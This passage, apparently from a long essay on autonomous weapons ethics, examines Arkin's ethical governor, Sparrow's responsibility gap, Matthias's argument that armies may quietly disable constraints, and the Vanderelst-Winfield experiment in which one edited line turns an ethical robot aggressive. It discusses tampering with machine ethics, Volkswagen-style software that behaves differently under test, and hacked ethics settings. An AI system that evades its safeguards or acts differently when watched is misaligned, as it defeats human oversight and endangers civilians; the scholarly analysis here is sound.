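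A change to the stored rules can do more damage than an override because it applies to every later mission. Arkin and colleagues require operators to be told of such changes and to accept them in writing, so a deleted prohibition would be hard to keep secret within a unit. But the operators would learn of the change only after others had decided on it.

The mission settings have no such protection. An officer could raise the necessity score of the convoy in the narrow street without a second key, and the lawyers would receive no notice of an override.

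### Sparrow's argument and Arkin's reply

The advisor is partly an answer to an argument by Robert Sparrow that *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (Robillard, 2025) still counts among the most popular moral objections to autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine attacks with full knowledge of the situation and for reasons of its own, not because of a targeting error. Perhaps it judges that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

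Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He thinks an enemy deserves at least this much respect, and that grieving relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. He then considers who could be held responsible.

The programmers would be responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it will make choices they could not predict or control. Holding them responsible would then be like holding parents responsible for what their grown children do.

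The commanding officer accepts a risk by sending the machine into battle, as an artillery officer does with shells that may land in the wrong place, but shells do not choose their targets. Sparrow argues that the more the machine really chooses for itself, the less the officer controls the outcome and the less fair it is to punish the officer for it.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. It can be responsible only if it can be punished, and on Sparrow's account it can be punished only if it can suffer. But a machine that could suffer in a way that people took seriously would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so armies would lose their main reason for using it.

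Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to be held responsible. He concludes that deploying the weapons would be unethical. Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects armies to drop this requirement as combat becomes faster and enemies target communications.

This argument is much stronger against the machine in Sparrow's example, which forms and revises its own values, than against the governor, which applies rules that people can read and does not learn during a mission. Arkin and colleagues rely on this difference. They argue that because engineers can inspect what the robot "believes", responsibility returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it. They think explicit acceptance of responsibility at every stage makes the problem solvable,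 although they admit it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve all of it. In a later chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin adds that a human is still in the loop at the highest level, because somebody has to give the robot its mission.

This reply needs more than the operator's acceptance of responsibility. A bus passenger who signed a form accepting responsibility for the driver's mistakes would still not be at fault for a crash. Unlike the passenger, the operator decided to launch the machine, and most later replies to Sparrow depend on that decision. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that commanders can be morally blamed because they could choose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. The philosopher Himmelreich argues that a commander has enough control to be responsible, and Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases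 somebody is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, Bo (2025) also disputes that targeting mistakes will always leave a gap in accountability. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states in the UN's conventional weapons treaty have taken a similar position, affirming that accountability cannot pass to machines.

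The best recent support for Sparrow's side comes from criminal law. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, discuss autonomous cyber weapons, but their point applies equally to drones. They cite the case of Tihomir Blaškić, in which the appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that superiors are liable for their subordinates' crimes only if they had information that put them on notice, and that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The statute of the International Criminal Court also covers military commanders who should have known of the crimes. Even so, a weapon that acts at machine speed may give no warning before it does harm. A commander could therefore be morally to blame for launching a risky weapon without being guilty of a crime.

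Armies have not settled the matter for decision-support systems either. The Cove, an Australian Army website, noted in 2026 that the country's doctrine did not yet specify what standard applies to a soldier who acts on an AI recommendation.

In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard defended a version of Arkin's idea, in which people knowingly accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon unpredictably does. They called this a "moral gambit" and limited it to non-lethal weapons, which would exclude the robots Arkin has in mind. In *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Chomanski objects that this responsibility will often be nominal, because armies rarely make anyone face consequences.

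### After an override

Overrides are the easiest case for Arkin because people decide to attack, so Sparrow's responsibility gap does not arise. Suppose a drone finds an enemy convoy beside a hospital, and its ethical governor blocks the attack. The operator and the commander both authorise an override, and the bomb kills several patients. The commander's own service holds the log of the override.

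If the software worked as designed and nobody altered the log, it would show who authorised the attack and when, which prohibition the governor had applied, and that the operator had acknowledged it. Neither of the two could plausibly claim that the drone had given no warning about the hospital. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that an audit trail provides the evidence needed to hold a commander to account and does not absolve the commander. The automatic notice would also make it harder for senior officers to claim ignorance if the same commander kept overriding the governor.

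The log would not prove that the attack was unlawful. The hospital might have closed, or the enemy might have been fighting from it, in which case it could have lost its protection under the law. Under the published procedure, the operator acknowledges the violations but does not have to give reasons for going ahead, so the same entries could come from a commander who had good information that the building was empty or from one who did not care. Investigators would need radio recordings, intelligence reports and witnesses to tell the two apart, and evidence from the ground to establish who had died.

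Access to the log depends on the service. Its lawyers and investigators could presumably read it, but the victims' families could not unless somebody released it. The notice to "International Authorities" would be the main safeguard, since it would put a record outside the service's control. But without a named recipient or a duty to send the notice, a state could leave this feature out. Malik and colleagues point out that a state can hold all the evidence international law might require and disclose none of it at home. They examined oversight bodies in six democracies, including the UK and the United States, and found that at most one could lawfully receive a notification about a particular autonomous cyber operation. The laws that give these bodies access to secret material often exclude current operations.

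They propose that governments notify such a body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. Its members could then question the staff who reviewed the decision in closed session, because it is harder to give consistent false testimony than to write a false report. They know of no direct test of this idea. In the hospital case, it would give somebody outside the service a reason to ask for the log.

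The decision to prosecute would probably also stay within the military. Chomanski quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report that called the US system "commander-driven". The report said that troops had little incentive to report violations and that a defendant's commanding officer could veto any prosecution. An automatic log would help with reporting, because it does not depend on a soldier coming forward, but it would not affect the veto. Congress has since transferred the decision to prosecute some serious offences, including murder and manslaughter, to specialised military prosecutors outside the accused's chain of command. This makes a veto by the commander's friends less likely, although the prosecutors still belong to the armed forces.

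Good evidence does not guarantee a penalty either. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike as necessary to prevent an attack on its troops, then later called it a tragic mistake. A high-level investigation found no violation of the law and left any discipline to commanders. Two senior generals recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary agreed. Nobody had overridden an ethical governor in Kabul, so a log like Arkin's might have made a difference by showing that the people responsible had received a specific warning, but the same officials would still have decided what to do about it.

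## The conflict of interest of those who build and use the governor

Arkin's logs and second keys are useful only if an army wants its ethical governor to work. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher and former software developer, doubts that it would. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argues that the name "governor" is misleading because it comes from the device that regulated the speed of a steam engine. The designers and operators of military robots have a conflict of interest that those of steam engines did not, and Matthias thinks it makes effective control of the robots impossible. In a German interview, Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he said that the military has no interest in ethical software that really works.

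### A speed governor and an ethical governor

James Watt's governor has two heavy balls on a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. A mill owner has good reason to keep the governor working, because a runaway engine breaks thread, wrecks machinery and may kill workers, and the owner pays for the damage.

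An ethical governor mainly protects people other than its owner. For example, it might block an attack on an enemy convoy because the bomb would destroy an apartment building. This protects the residents, but it also helps the enemy, whose convoy may go on to kill soldiers of the army that owns the drone. A failure of the governor would have benefited that army and harmed the residents.

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

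1. A safeguard keeps working only if the people who control it want it to, or if somebody else can make them maintain it.
2. The owner of a steam engine wants the speed governor to work, because the owner suffers if it fails.
3. An ethical governor restrains an army for the sake of other people, and sometimes to the enemy's advantage.
4. An army that wants to win may therefore gain when its ethical governor fails.
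5. The army pays for the software, controls its settings and keeps the code secret, so nobody outside can make the army maintain it.
6. Therefore nobody should rely on the governor when it stands between the army and something the army badly wants.

The third premise is partly a claim about what morality is. Matthias holds that moral rules exist so that people can decide impartially, and an impartial rule will sometimes favour the enemy. He expects the military to avoid this by programming an interpretation of the rules that favours its own side.

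The other premises are empirical. The second is mostly true, but there were exceptions even with steam engines. Crews of American river steamboats sometimes tied down the safety valves on their boilers to win a race. Whether the fifth is true depends on what courts, legislatures and journalists can find out, which varies by country.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because unlawful attacks do not always help an army win. In a counter-insurgency, dead civilians can turn a population against the troops who need its help, so the army has its own reason to want a working governor. But Arkin would reserve such robots for high-intensity combat and wars between states, where an army usually depends less on the goodwill of people living near its targets. Matthias's premise is therefore more plausible in the wars Arkin intended the design for.

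In the Army's 2006 survey in Iraq, just under 10% of soldiers and Marines reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. In *Mors ex Machina*, Bloomfield and Vurdubakis reproduce this figure from Arkin's own list. It supports the premise a little, because it suggests that some units adjust the rules when the rules hinder the mission, but it does not distinguish harmless changes from unlawful ones.

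These premises support a conclusion about reliability, which is weaker than Matthias's claim that effective control is impossible. An army that may gain from a failure will not necessarily cause one.

An army could also benefit from owning a governor without wanting it to work. Volkswagen benefited in a similar way from the emission controls in its diesel cars, which US regulators announced in 2015 ran fully only when the software detected a test. The controls protected the public, but the company wrote the code, and customers and regulators could not easily see what it did. Volkswagen profited because its engines appeared clean. Matthias suspects something similar of the governor, and told Reisener and Lehr that it was no wonder Arkin, with US Army funding, reported successes to reassure the public. This is unfair to Arkin, who published a list of the problems he had not solved and said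 that nobody should field the prototype as it stood. The suspicion is more reasonable about a future army, since a governor could reassure voters even if somebody had deactivated half its constraints.

### When self-interest is enough to keep a constraint

A small model can show when the conflict of interest would defeat the governor. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, and Matthias does not use it. Let B be the military gain from dropping a constraint, p the chance that the army is caught, and L the cost to the army if it is. A purely self-interested army keeps the constraint only if

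p × L > B

| Situation | p | L | B | p × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak oversight | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 5 | Constraint dropped |
| Better oversight | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 20 | Constraint kept |
| Better oversight, but the war is going badly | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Constraint dropped |
| Better oversight, but penalties are light | 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 8 | Constraint dropped |

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the constraint stays in place only if the chance of being caught is above B/L, or 0.1. If the gain triples, the chance has to be above 0.3. Oversight that is adequate in a quiet year may therefore be too weak in a desperate one, when the temptation to drop constraints is greatest.

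The chance of being caught, p, also depends on whether somebody outside the army notices an unlawful attack, traces it to the missing constraint, and is free to publish or prosecute. If the chances of these steps are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, p is 0.2. If keeping the army's code and logs secret cuts the chance of tracing the attack to 0.1, p drops to 0.04, even though outsiders are just as likely to notice the attack.

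Meeting Matthias's own demands would raise p. He wants the whole programme to be open to the public and democratically approved, and he wants independent third parties to design and build the ethical software. He asks who has ever read and approved the code, and whether the enemy can read it, since the enemy has an interest in moral treatment. But if everything were published, an enemy who knew the settings could shelter wherever the robot would not fire. Publishing the constraints that come from the law of war would be less risky, since that law is already public. An army could show the certainty thresholds and mission orders to independent inspectors bound to secrecy.

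The model omits much of what restrains real armies. Many officers sincerely believe in the law of war and would follow it even if nobody could catch them. Commanders also care about discipline, because troops who learn to ignore one rule may ignore others. Reciprocity can matter too, since an enemy whose prisoners are murdered may murder prisoners in return. If S, D and R stand for the weight of sincere commitment, discipline and reciprocity, the condition becomes

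p × L + S + D + R > B

In the first row of the table, the constraint would then stay in place if S, D and R added up to more than 5. However, the model treats an army as one person who both receives the gain and suffers the consequences. In practice, a colonel may get the credit for a successful strike while the government deals with the scandal years later, so even a large L may hardly influence the colonel.

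### What the constraints leave out

Matthias's other objections would apply even to an army that had no wish to cheat. One concerns what he calls the "reference ethical action". A speed governor uses negative feedback to correct any deviation from a target, say 60 turns a minute. Matthias argues that moral behaviour does not work like this, and it is certainly hard to say what the target would be, since honest officers can disagree about proportionality without either deviating from a known correct answer.

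The objection is slightly inaccurate about Arkin's software. The governor accepts or rejects a proposed attack and does not steer the robot towards a target. Negative feedback is closer to what Arkin's ethical adaptor does after an unexpectedly destructive attack. But the governor also needs a standard that somebody has fixed in advance. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis point out that the design assumes every lethal action is clearly either permissible or impermissible.

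This way of thinking about ethics came partly from outside engineering. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) connects it to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and also finds it in academic philosophy. Schwarz argues that much analytic work on justified harm, from the trolley problem onwards, treats ethics as an algorithmic puzzle.

Matthias also thinks the governor leaves no room for conscience and dissent. Arkin imagined a robot with a right to refuse unethical orders, but in another passage that Bloomfield and Vurdubakis quote, he says he does not want it to form its own beliefs about the morality of lethal force, only to apply those that humanity has already written into the law of war and the rules of engagement. The robot could therefore refuse an order that broke its rules but could not object to the rules themselves. Two soldiers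 might agree on every fact about a target and on what the law allows, and one might still refuse to shoot because he thinks the war is unjust, whereas two robots with the same facts and settings would make the same decision.

Removing a soldier's conscience from the decision can help civilians, because a soldier's private morality may be worse than the law. In the Iraq survey, a third or more of troops would have allowed torture. Such views don't affect the governor, which is an advantage as long as its rules are good. When the rules are bad, it is a disadvantage, because the software will not notice the problem, though a person might.

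A further objection is that the design confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules. The law of war sets a minimum standard and applies equally to an invader and the country it invades, so a governor could enforce it perfectly throughout a war of conquest. Rules of engagement also serve military and political aims. In *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, the computer scientist William Fleischman recalls that NATO ordered its planes to stay above 15,000 feet during the Kosovo campaign of 1999 to avoid losing pilots. Planes at that height mistook a convoy of refugees for Serbian tanks and bombed it. The order protected pilots but increased the risk to civilians, so a robot that followed it exactly would not necessarily have acted ethically.

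Matthias sees a contradiction in the Kosovo rules of engagement that Arkin cites in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes enemy aircraft flying over enemy territory legitimate targets, and Matthias reads this as including airliners. The governor would handle this better than he suggests, because it blocks an attack if any prohibition applies, so an airliner would be safe if the robot recognised it. Airliners would still be in danger if a programmer coded the second rule and left out the first. A human officer would probably read the two rules together and understand what they meant.

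Arkin thinks that "battlefield ethics are more clear-cut and precise than everyday or professional ethics". This is true of some rules, such as the ban on attacking people who have surrendered, but much less true of proportionality. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis quote the philosopher Peter Asaro's observation that the laws governing weapons and tactics are open to challenge and interpretation in various courts.

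These choices of interpretation are open to Matthias's democratic objection that experiments with "moral" robots could end up regulating ethical questions ad hoc, away from public scrutiny. For example, a few engineers and officers would fill in the damage table of a real weapon. Armies already write their rules of engagement in secret, and Matthias complains that nobody can find out afterwards who wrote them or hold those people to account. Software would add a second closed group, the programmers. But it would also leave a more exact record than a commander's judgement does, though the army might not let anyone read it.

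In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built experimental ethical robots, also calls ethics for the humans who make robots "a much more pressing concern" than ethics for the robots. His reason is the rapid development of civilian machines such as driverless cars, not a suspicion of armies, but he notes that work on the ethics of robot makers is already producing standards and policy. Outsiders would at least be able to compare a military design with public standards.

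### Fleischman's objection from software engineering

Matthias doubts that an army would want a working governor, but Fleischman doubts that anyone could build one. He borrows an argument from Anne Gerdes and Peter Øhrstrøm, who drew on the logician A. N. Prior. They argue that a formal system that captured all moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant moral rule and every relevant fact about the situation, which amounts to "a God's eye view". Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think that programmers may still be able to formalise important parts of ethics for a specific context. Fleischman replies that combat changes too much to count as a specific context, and concludes that Arkin's goal is impossible.

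Fleischman's conclusion is too strong for what Arkin proposed. Arkin wanted software for narrow tasks, such as clearing a building, that would apply a few legal rules and forbid lethal force in any situation those rules did not cover. This is a sensible precaution, but as Bloomfield and Vurdubakis observe, the robot first has to recognise that the rules do not cover its situation. A robot that mistakes a funeral for a military gathering will not recognise this. Fleischman's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt any claim that a governor would prevent all unlawful attacks, but it does not rule out a governor that prevents some.

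Fleischman compares the governor to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s "Star Wars" plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The software engineer David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project because he thought its software could never be trustworthy. It would have had to work the first time, against an attack that nobody could rehearse. Fleischman thinks computer scientists of good conscience should condemn ethical governors in the same way. The comparison is only partly fair, because engineers could test a robot that clears buildings thousands of times before a war, though not against a real enemy who was studying its rules for ways to exploit them.

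Fleischman's most concrete example is the USS Vincennes, which Arkin uses to illustrate scenario fulfilment. The warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Fleischman blames the software at least as much as the crew. Relying on Wikipedia, he says the ships' radar network gave the airliner a label it had recently used for a friendly fighter coming in to land, which helped make the climbing airliner look like a descending attacker. The US Navy's own investigation found that the combat system had worked as designed, and emphasised the stress on the crew.

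The two explanations are compatible, since a confusing display is most dangerous when its users are under stress, but they point to different remedies. If the crew was the problem, a robot without fear looks like an improvement. If the labelling was the problem, a robot would have received the same bad information, and nobody on board could have questioned it. An institution also has some interest in blaming the crew. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis see the ethical robot as part of a wider habit of blaming misconduct on individuals who break an organisation's code rather than on the organisation.

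Fleischman also raises what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. Large software projects take years, and people join and leave the team, so when the program fails it may be impossible to say who was at fault. He accepts this risk for some useful technologies but not for machines that kill. Arkin's responsibility advisor could help identify who launched a mission, but it would be much less help in finding the programmer who wrote a faulty line of code six years earlier, especially if that programmer had only misunderstood someone else's specification.

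Finally, Fleischman suggests that scientists may do this research to soothe their consciences about taking public money for work they know to be destructive. He offers no evidence about their motives, and a scientist with a guilty conscience could still write good software. But his suggestion extends Matthias's argument from armies to researchers, who may also gain from a project that sounds ethical whether or not it succeeds.

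### Armies that bind themselves

An obvious reply to Matthias is that armies already accept limits they could have avoided. They employ lawyers, prosecute some of their own soldiers and sign treaties. The US Army paid for the survey that exposed its troops' attitudes to civilians, and the results became public. Matthias also relies on self-restraint, because he would prefer an international ban on autonomous weapons, modelled on the landmine ban and monitored by the United Nations. States that would join and obey such a ban could presumably also keep a governor switched on.

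The landmine ban shows how far this reply holds. Most states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. They seem to have joined sincerely and changed their minds when the military value of the mines rose, which in the model is an increase in B. But they had to give months of public notice, while an army could deactivate a constraint in an afternoon without telling anyone.

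Robots may also weaken some of the motives for restraint. Fleischman argues that when one side has overwhelming technology, the two sides lose the respect that comes from sharing the same risks, and both become more willing to abandon the limits on barbarity. An army that sends machines also exposes fewer soldiers to capture, so it has less reason to fear retaliation against prisoners.

### Soldiers who refuse and programs that are copied

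Another reply is that Matthias's objection applies equally to training human soldiers. An army teaches its soldiers the law of war but may gain when they break it. If this conflict of interest makes ethical software worthless, it should make ethical training worthless too, which hardly anyone believes.

Human soldiers can each refuse an order. Matthias cites Germans who saved lives by disobeying orders under the Third Reich, and soldiers who refused to fire on their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. He thinks both episodes would have been far worse with robots that obeyed every order. A commander who wants a massacre has to find enough people willing to carry it out, but a single edit to a robot's program changes every robot that runs it. Winfield (2018) found that reversing a single value in an experimental robot was enough to turn its behaviour from ethical to aggressive.

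The more soldiers an unlawful attack needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. If it needs 20 soldiers who decide independently, and each has only a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Twenty robots with the same software and information would all refuse or all fire. Real soldiers do not decide independently, since they watch one another and fear punishment, and one refusal may not stop the attack. But a soldier who refuses is also a witness, so replacing soldiers with robots lowers both the chance of a refusal and the chance that those who ordered the attack are caught.

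This answer has limits, because most soldiers in history have obeyed, and a large share of those in the Iraq survey did not agree that they would report a comrade for killing an innocent civilian. The people who edit the software can also refuse, although there are fewer of them and they are further from the victims. Copying software has benefits too. Matthias acknowledges, when discussing civilian machines, that five years in prison may not improve an offender, while reprogramming can reliably stop a machine from repeating a particular fault. A well-run army could correct a bad rule across its whole fleet overnight, though a badly run one could spread it just as fast. Later designers have proposed weapons that refuse certain orders from their own operators, which would restore some of the check that soldiers provide, unless someone removed that function from the software.

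Matthias has a weaker answer to the survey. He told Reisener and Lehr that every shop has some shoplifters, but nobody suggests that only machines should go shopping. But killing civilians, unlike shoplifting, is serious enough to justify drastic remedies if they work.

### Imperfect rules that save lives

A governor might also be worth having even if its owners sometimes cheat. If an army keeps most of the governor's constraints active most of the time, some people will live who would otherwise have died. This is an argument from consequences, the kind that Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, say earlier defenders of autonomous weapons made. Matthias concedes that a machine might conceivably behave better than a soldier if independent people wrote the software, the code were public and there were a moral consensus on conduct in war, but he denies that these conditions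 hold.

The reply is convincing if the army would use the same robots anyway, but less so if the governor is the reason for using them. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks in a campaign and 20 are unlawful, while robots with an imperfect governor would halve the rate to 10 in 1,000. If robots make attacks so cheap and safe for the army that it carries out 3,000, the number of unlawful attacks rises to 30. The governor reduces the number of unlawful attacks only if the army carries out fewer than 2,000 attacks in total. These numbers are invented, but the worry comes from Fleischman, who argues that confidence in superior technology makes governments more willing to go to war.

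Simpson and Müller base their defense of autonomous weapons on just war theory rather than on adding up lives. In that theory, a benefit to many people does not automatically justify a wrong to one. On that view, fewer unlawful deaths overall would not excuse an army that had deliberately removed the rule protecting a particular hospital. The patients could fairly complain that their deaths were a choice, even if the same software had saved people elsewhere.

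## An experiment: an ethical robot made harmful by one line of code

The roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield showed in an experiment that a small edit can make an ethical robot harmful. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, a preprint in 2016 and a conference paper in 2018, describes a laboratory robot that helps a player win a game. When one line of its code is changed, the robot competes with the player, and with a different change to the same line, it makes the player lose. The robot carried no weapon and the game had no real stakes, so it is debatable how far the result applies to military robots.

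### The shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under a cup, moves the cups around and takes bets on where the ball is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player whose robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision. An ethical Walter points out the right cup and stops the player from choosing a wrong one.

They built a version of this with two Nao robots, humanoids 60 cm tall. A red one stood in for the human player, and a blue one was the assistant. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and had two marked positions that served as response buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. Overhead cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second.

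In each trial, the researchers made one button correct and told the assistant, but not the "human", which one it was. They also chose which button the human would walk towards first. A correct choice counted as a reward and a wrong one as a penalty. The assistant had no goal of its own at the start, so it stood still until its ethical software selected an action.

That software, the Ethical Layer, supplements the robot's ordinary controller, as Arkin's governor does. About once a second it runs through three steps:

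1. It generates five options for the assistant: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button.
2. It predicts where both robots will end up under each option. It infers the human's goal from the direction of movement, and assumes that the robots will stop if they come within half a metre of each other. It also assumes that the human will go wherever the assistant points.
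3. It evaluates each predicted outcome with a score. If the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2, it makes the assistant carry out the best option.

A loop like this can fail even when its programmers are honest. Winfield has described an earlier robot that predicted the results of about 30 possible actions every half second. When a stand-in for a human headed for a "hole", the robot intercepted it in every run. When he added a second stand-in, also in danger, the robot often dithered between the two, and in one run it saved neither, although it could easily have reached one of them.

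### One score, used in three ways

The score depends on d, the distance in metres between a robot's final position and the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(d − t)</sup>)

The researchers set β, which controls how steeply the score rises, to 10. They set t, the distance at which the score is exactly one half, to 0.25. For a robot standing on the wrong button, d is 0, so q = 1 / (1 + e<sup>2.5</sup>), or about 0.08. Other distances give these scores:

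| Final distance from the wrong button | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.5 m | 0.92 |
| 1 m | 0.999 |

The formula measures only how far someone is from the wrong button. A human who ended up a metre from the wrong button without reaching the correct one would score almost as well as a winner. This does not matter much in the game, but it shows that somebody had already decided what counted as a good result for the human.

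The software calculates the score once for the human (q<sub>h</sub>) and once for the assistant (q<sub>e</sub>). The line that the researchers changed determines which value the assistant maximises:

| Version | Value maximised | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q<sub>h</sub> | Assistant does nothing | Assistant points to the correct button, and the human changes course |
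| Competitive | q<sub>e</sub> | Assistant walks to the correct button and blocks the human | Assistant walks to the correct button, and the human loses |
| Aggressive | −q<sub>h</sub> | Assistant points to the wrong button, and the human changes course | Assistant does nothing |

Suppose the human is walking towards the wrong button and the buttons are at least a metre apart. The human will score 0.08 if the assistant does nothing and nearly 1 if it points to the correct button, so the ethical version points. In the aggressive version, the same outcomes are worth −0.08 and nearly −1, so it does nothing. When the human is walking towards the correct button, the aggressive version gets nearly −1 for doing nothing and −0.08 for pointing to the wrong button, so it points.

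If the human is already going the right way, the ethical version assigns the same value to pointing to the correct button as to doing nothing. The researchers do not explain how the software breaks such ties, but in the trials the assistant stood still.

The published traces cover three runs of each combination, which is enough to show that the change works but not how often it would fail. The outcome follows almost directly from the formula, and Vanderelst and Winfield call it "hardly surprising". The experiment is still useful because it shows how much of the program stayed the same. The aggressive robot needed the ethical robot's information about the correct button and its ability to predict what the human would do.

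A spectator would also have trouble telling the two robots apart, because both point in some trials and stand still in others. The ethical robot stands still when the human is right and the aggressive robot does so when the human is wrong, so a spectator would have to know the correct button or read the line of code to notice a problem.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects the views of eight researchers, including Winfield, who argues that an act is ethical because of the intention behind it. In his view, robots have no intentions, but their designers do, and an ethical machine puts its designers' good intentions into practice. By the same reasoning, the aggressive robot puts bad intentions into practice just as competently.

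### Manufacturers, users and hackers

Vanderelst and Winfield identify three risks from their result. One is that a dishonest manufacturer could build unethical behaviour into a robot for profit, and they cite the Volkswagen case. They see no technical remedy, but expect that companies would be deterred by fear for their reputations, and that standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, would help. Neither would do much to prevent unethical behaviour in a weapon if its code were secret and its only customer had asked for that behaviour.

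Adjustable ethics settings are another risk, because a user or support engineer could take the robot outside its "ethical envelope", by mistake or on purpose. The proposed remedy is to hard-code the ethics so that neither can change them. An army could do this only with rules that never change, such as the ban on attacking the wounded.

The researchers consider hacking the most serious risk. They imagine someone tampering with the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turning the cars into lethal weapons. Hackers can also attack cars without explicit ethics, but the researchers argue that turning those cars into weapons would be much harder. With explicit ethics, a few rules control the robot's conduct, and in Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield calls that code a "single point of vulnerability". Encryption and having the robot authenticate its rules with a secure server would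 help, but the researchers doubt that either would stop a determined hacker willing to steal the keys.

These defences are meant to stop outsiders. An army holds the keys to its own robots, so authentication would confirm only that the army had approved the rules. If the army had approved bad rules, the robot would pass the check.

### Winfield's change of view

Winfield has changed his mind about ethical robots more than once. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he recalled writing two years earlier that robots cannot be ethical, but said he now thought a "minimally ethical" robot was possible. In August 2016 he announced the experiment in a blog post also called *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. He argued there that engineers should build ethical robots because the benefits "far outweigh the risks", and that the solution was to make a robot's ethics impossible to hack.

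By February 2018, Winfield was no longer sure that ethical robots were a good idea. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he concluded that even with strong ethical governance, the danger of tampering raised very serious doubts about ethical decision-making in real safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. He was firmer in the title of his 2025 talk, writing that "we probably shouldn't" make an ethical robot. In the talk, he also noted that no ethical robots yet existed in the real world.

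The 2016 and 2018 versions of the paper report the same experiment, with the same formula, parameters and results, so it supports the later conclusion no more strongly than the earlier one. The authors had changed their judgement of how likely tampering was and how well anyone could prevent it. It was sensible to reconsider both, but they had no new data on either.

Winfield's doubts are also narrower than his titles suggest. In a footnote, he limits them to robots that use ethical rules to choose their behaviour, which Moor calls explicit agents. He still thinks that engineers must design every robot to minimise ethical harm, which would make it an implicit agent. For weapons, this would favour a missile that cannot arm itself outside a fixed area over one that decides case by case, though somebody would still have to set the area.

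Cave et al. (2019), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, take the danger of corruption seriously and add that a corrupted machine that was good at moral explanation might persuade people to accept what it did. But they also point out that machines without ethical reasoning are open to error and corruption too, and that adding such reasoning might make some of them more resilient. They do not test either possibility. The philosopher Erica Neely, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, thinks it unreasonable to demand that machines be free from misuse. She observes that she could drop a heavy object on someone's head, but nobody tries to make all objects light.

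### From a game to a weapon

The Nao robot has a single score, so reversing that score reverses the whole purpose of the software. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper judged Winfield's earlier robot to be consequentialist, meaning it chooses actions by their results. The Nao robot works the same way, and its Ethical Layer can start actions as well as prevent them.

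Arkin's governor can only permit or block attacks, so deleting the rule that protects hospitals removes a restraint but does not make the robot seek out hospitals. If somebody reversed the governor's final decision, which the override allows, the governor would permit the attacks it should block. But the robot would still be looking for convoys, and its operators would soon notice that it refused to attack any lawful target.

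This difference offers limited comfort, because an armed drone is already looking for something to attack. It matters little to the people in the apartment building whether the software targeted them or took no account of them. A weapon without its prohibitions may be more like the competitive robot than the aggressive one. The competitive robot's score left out the human completely, and the robot blocked her only because she was in the way.

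One part of the governor, the collateral damage estimator, does resemble the Nao's score, because someone could use its predictions to find the most harmful release position instead of the least harmful. This is an example of Vanderelst and Winfield's more general point that a robot needs to know a good deal about people to protect them, and that others can exploit this knowledge. But an army that wanted to bomb hospitals would have little need for ethical software to find them.

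Their claim that explicit ethics makes a robot uniquely vulnerable also applies poorly to military robots. It is plausible for a car or a care robot, because an attacker could turn a fairly harmless machine into a dangerous one. But a military robot is already a weapon, so disabling its ethics leaves roughly the weapon the army would have had without them.

The experiment is more relevant to decision-support systems, because the ethical and aggressive robots only point and the human acts on their advice. The researchers programmed the red robot to follow every suggestion, whereas real people would be more suspicious, at least after losing a few times. But a staff officer who has to check dozens of recommended targets in a morning, with no independent information about them, is not much better placed than the red robot to recognise bad advice.

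### What happens when the ethical software fails

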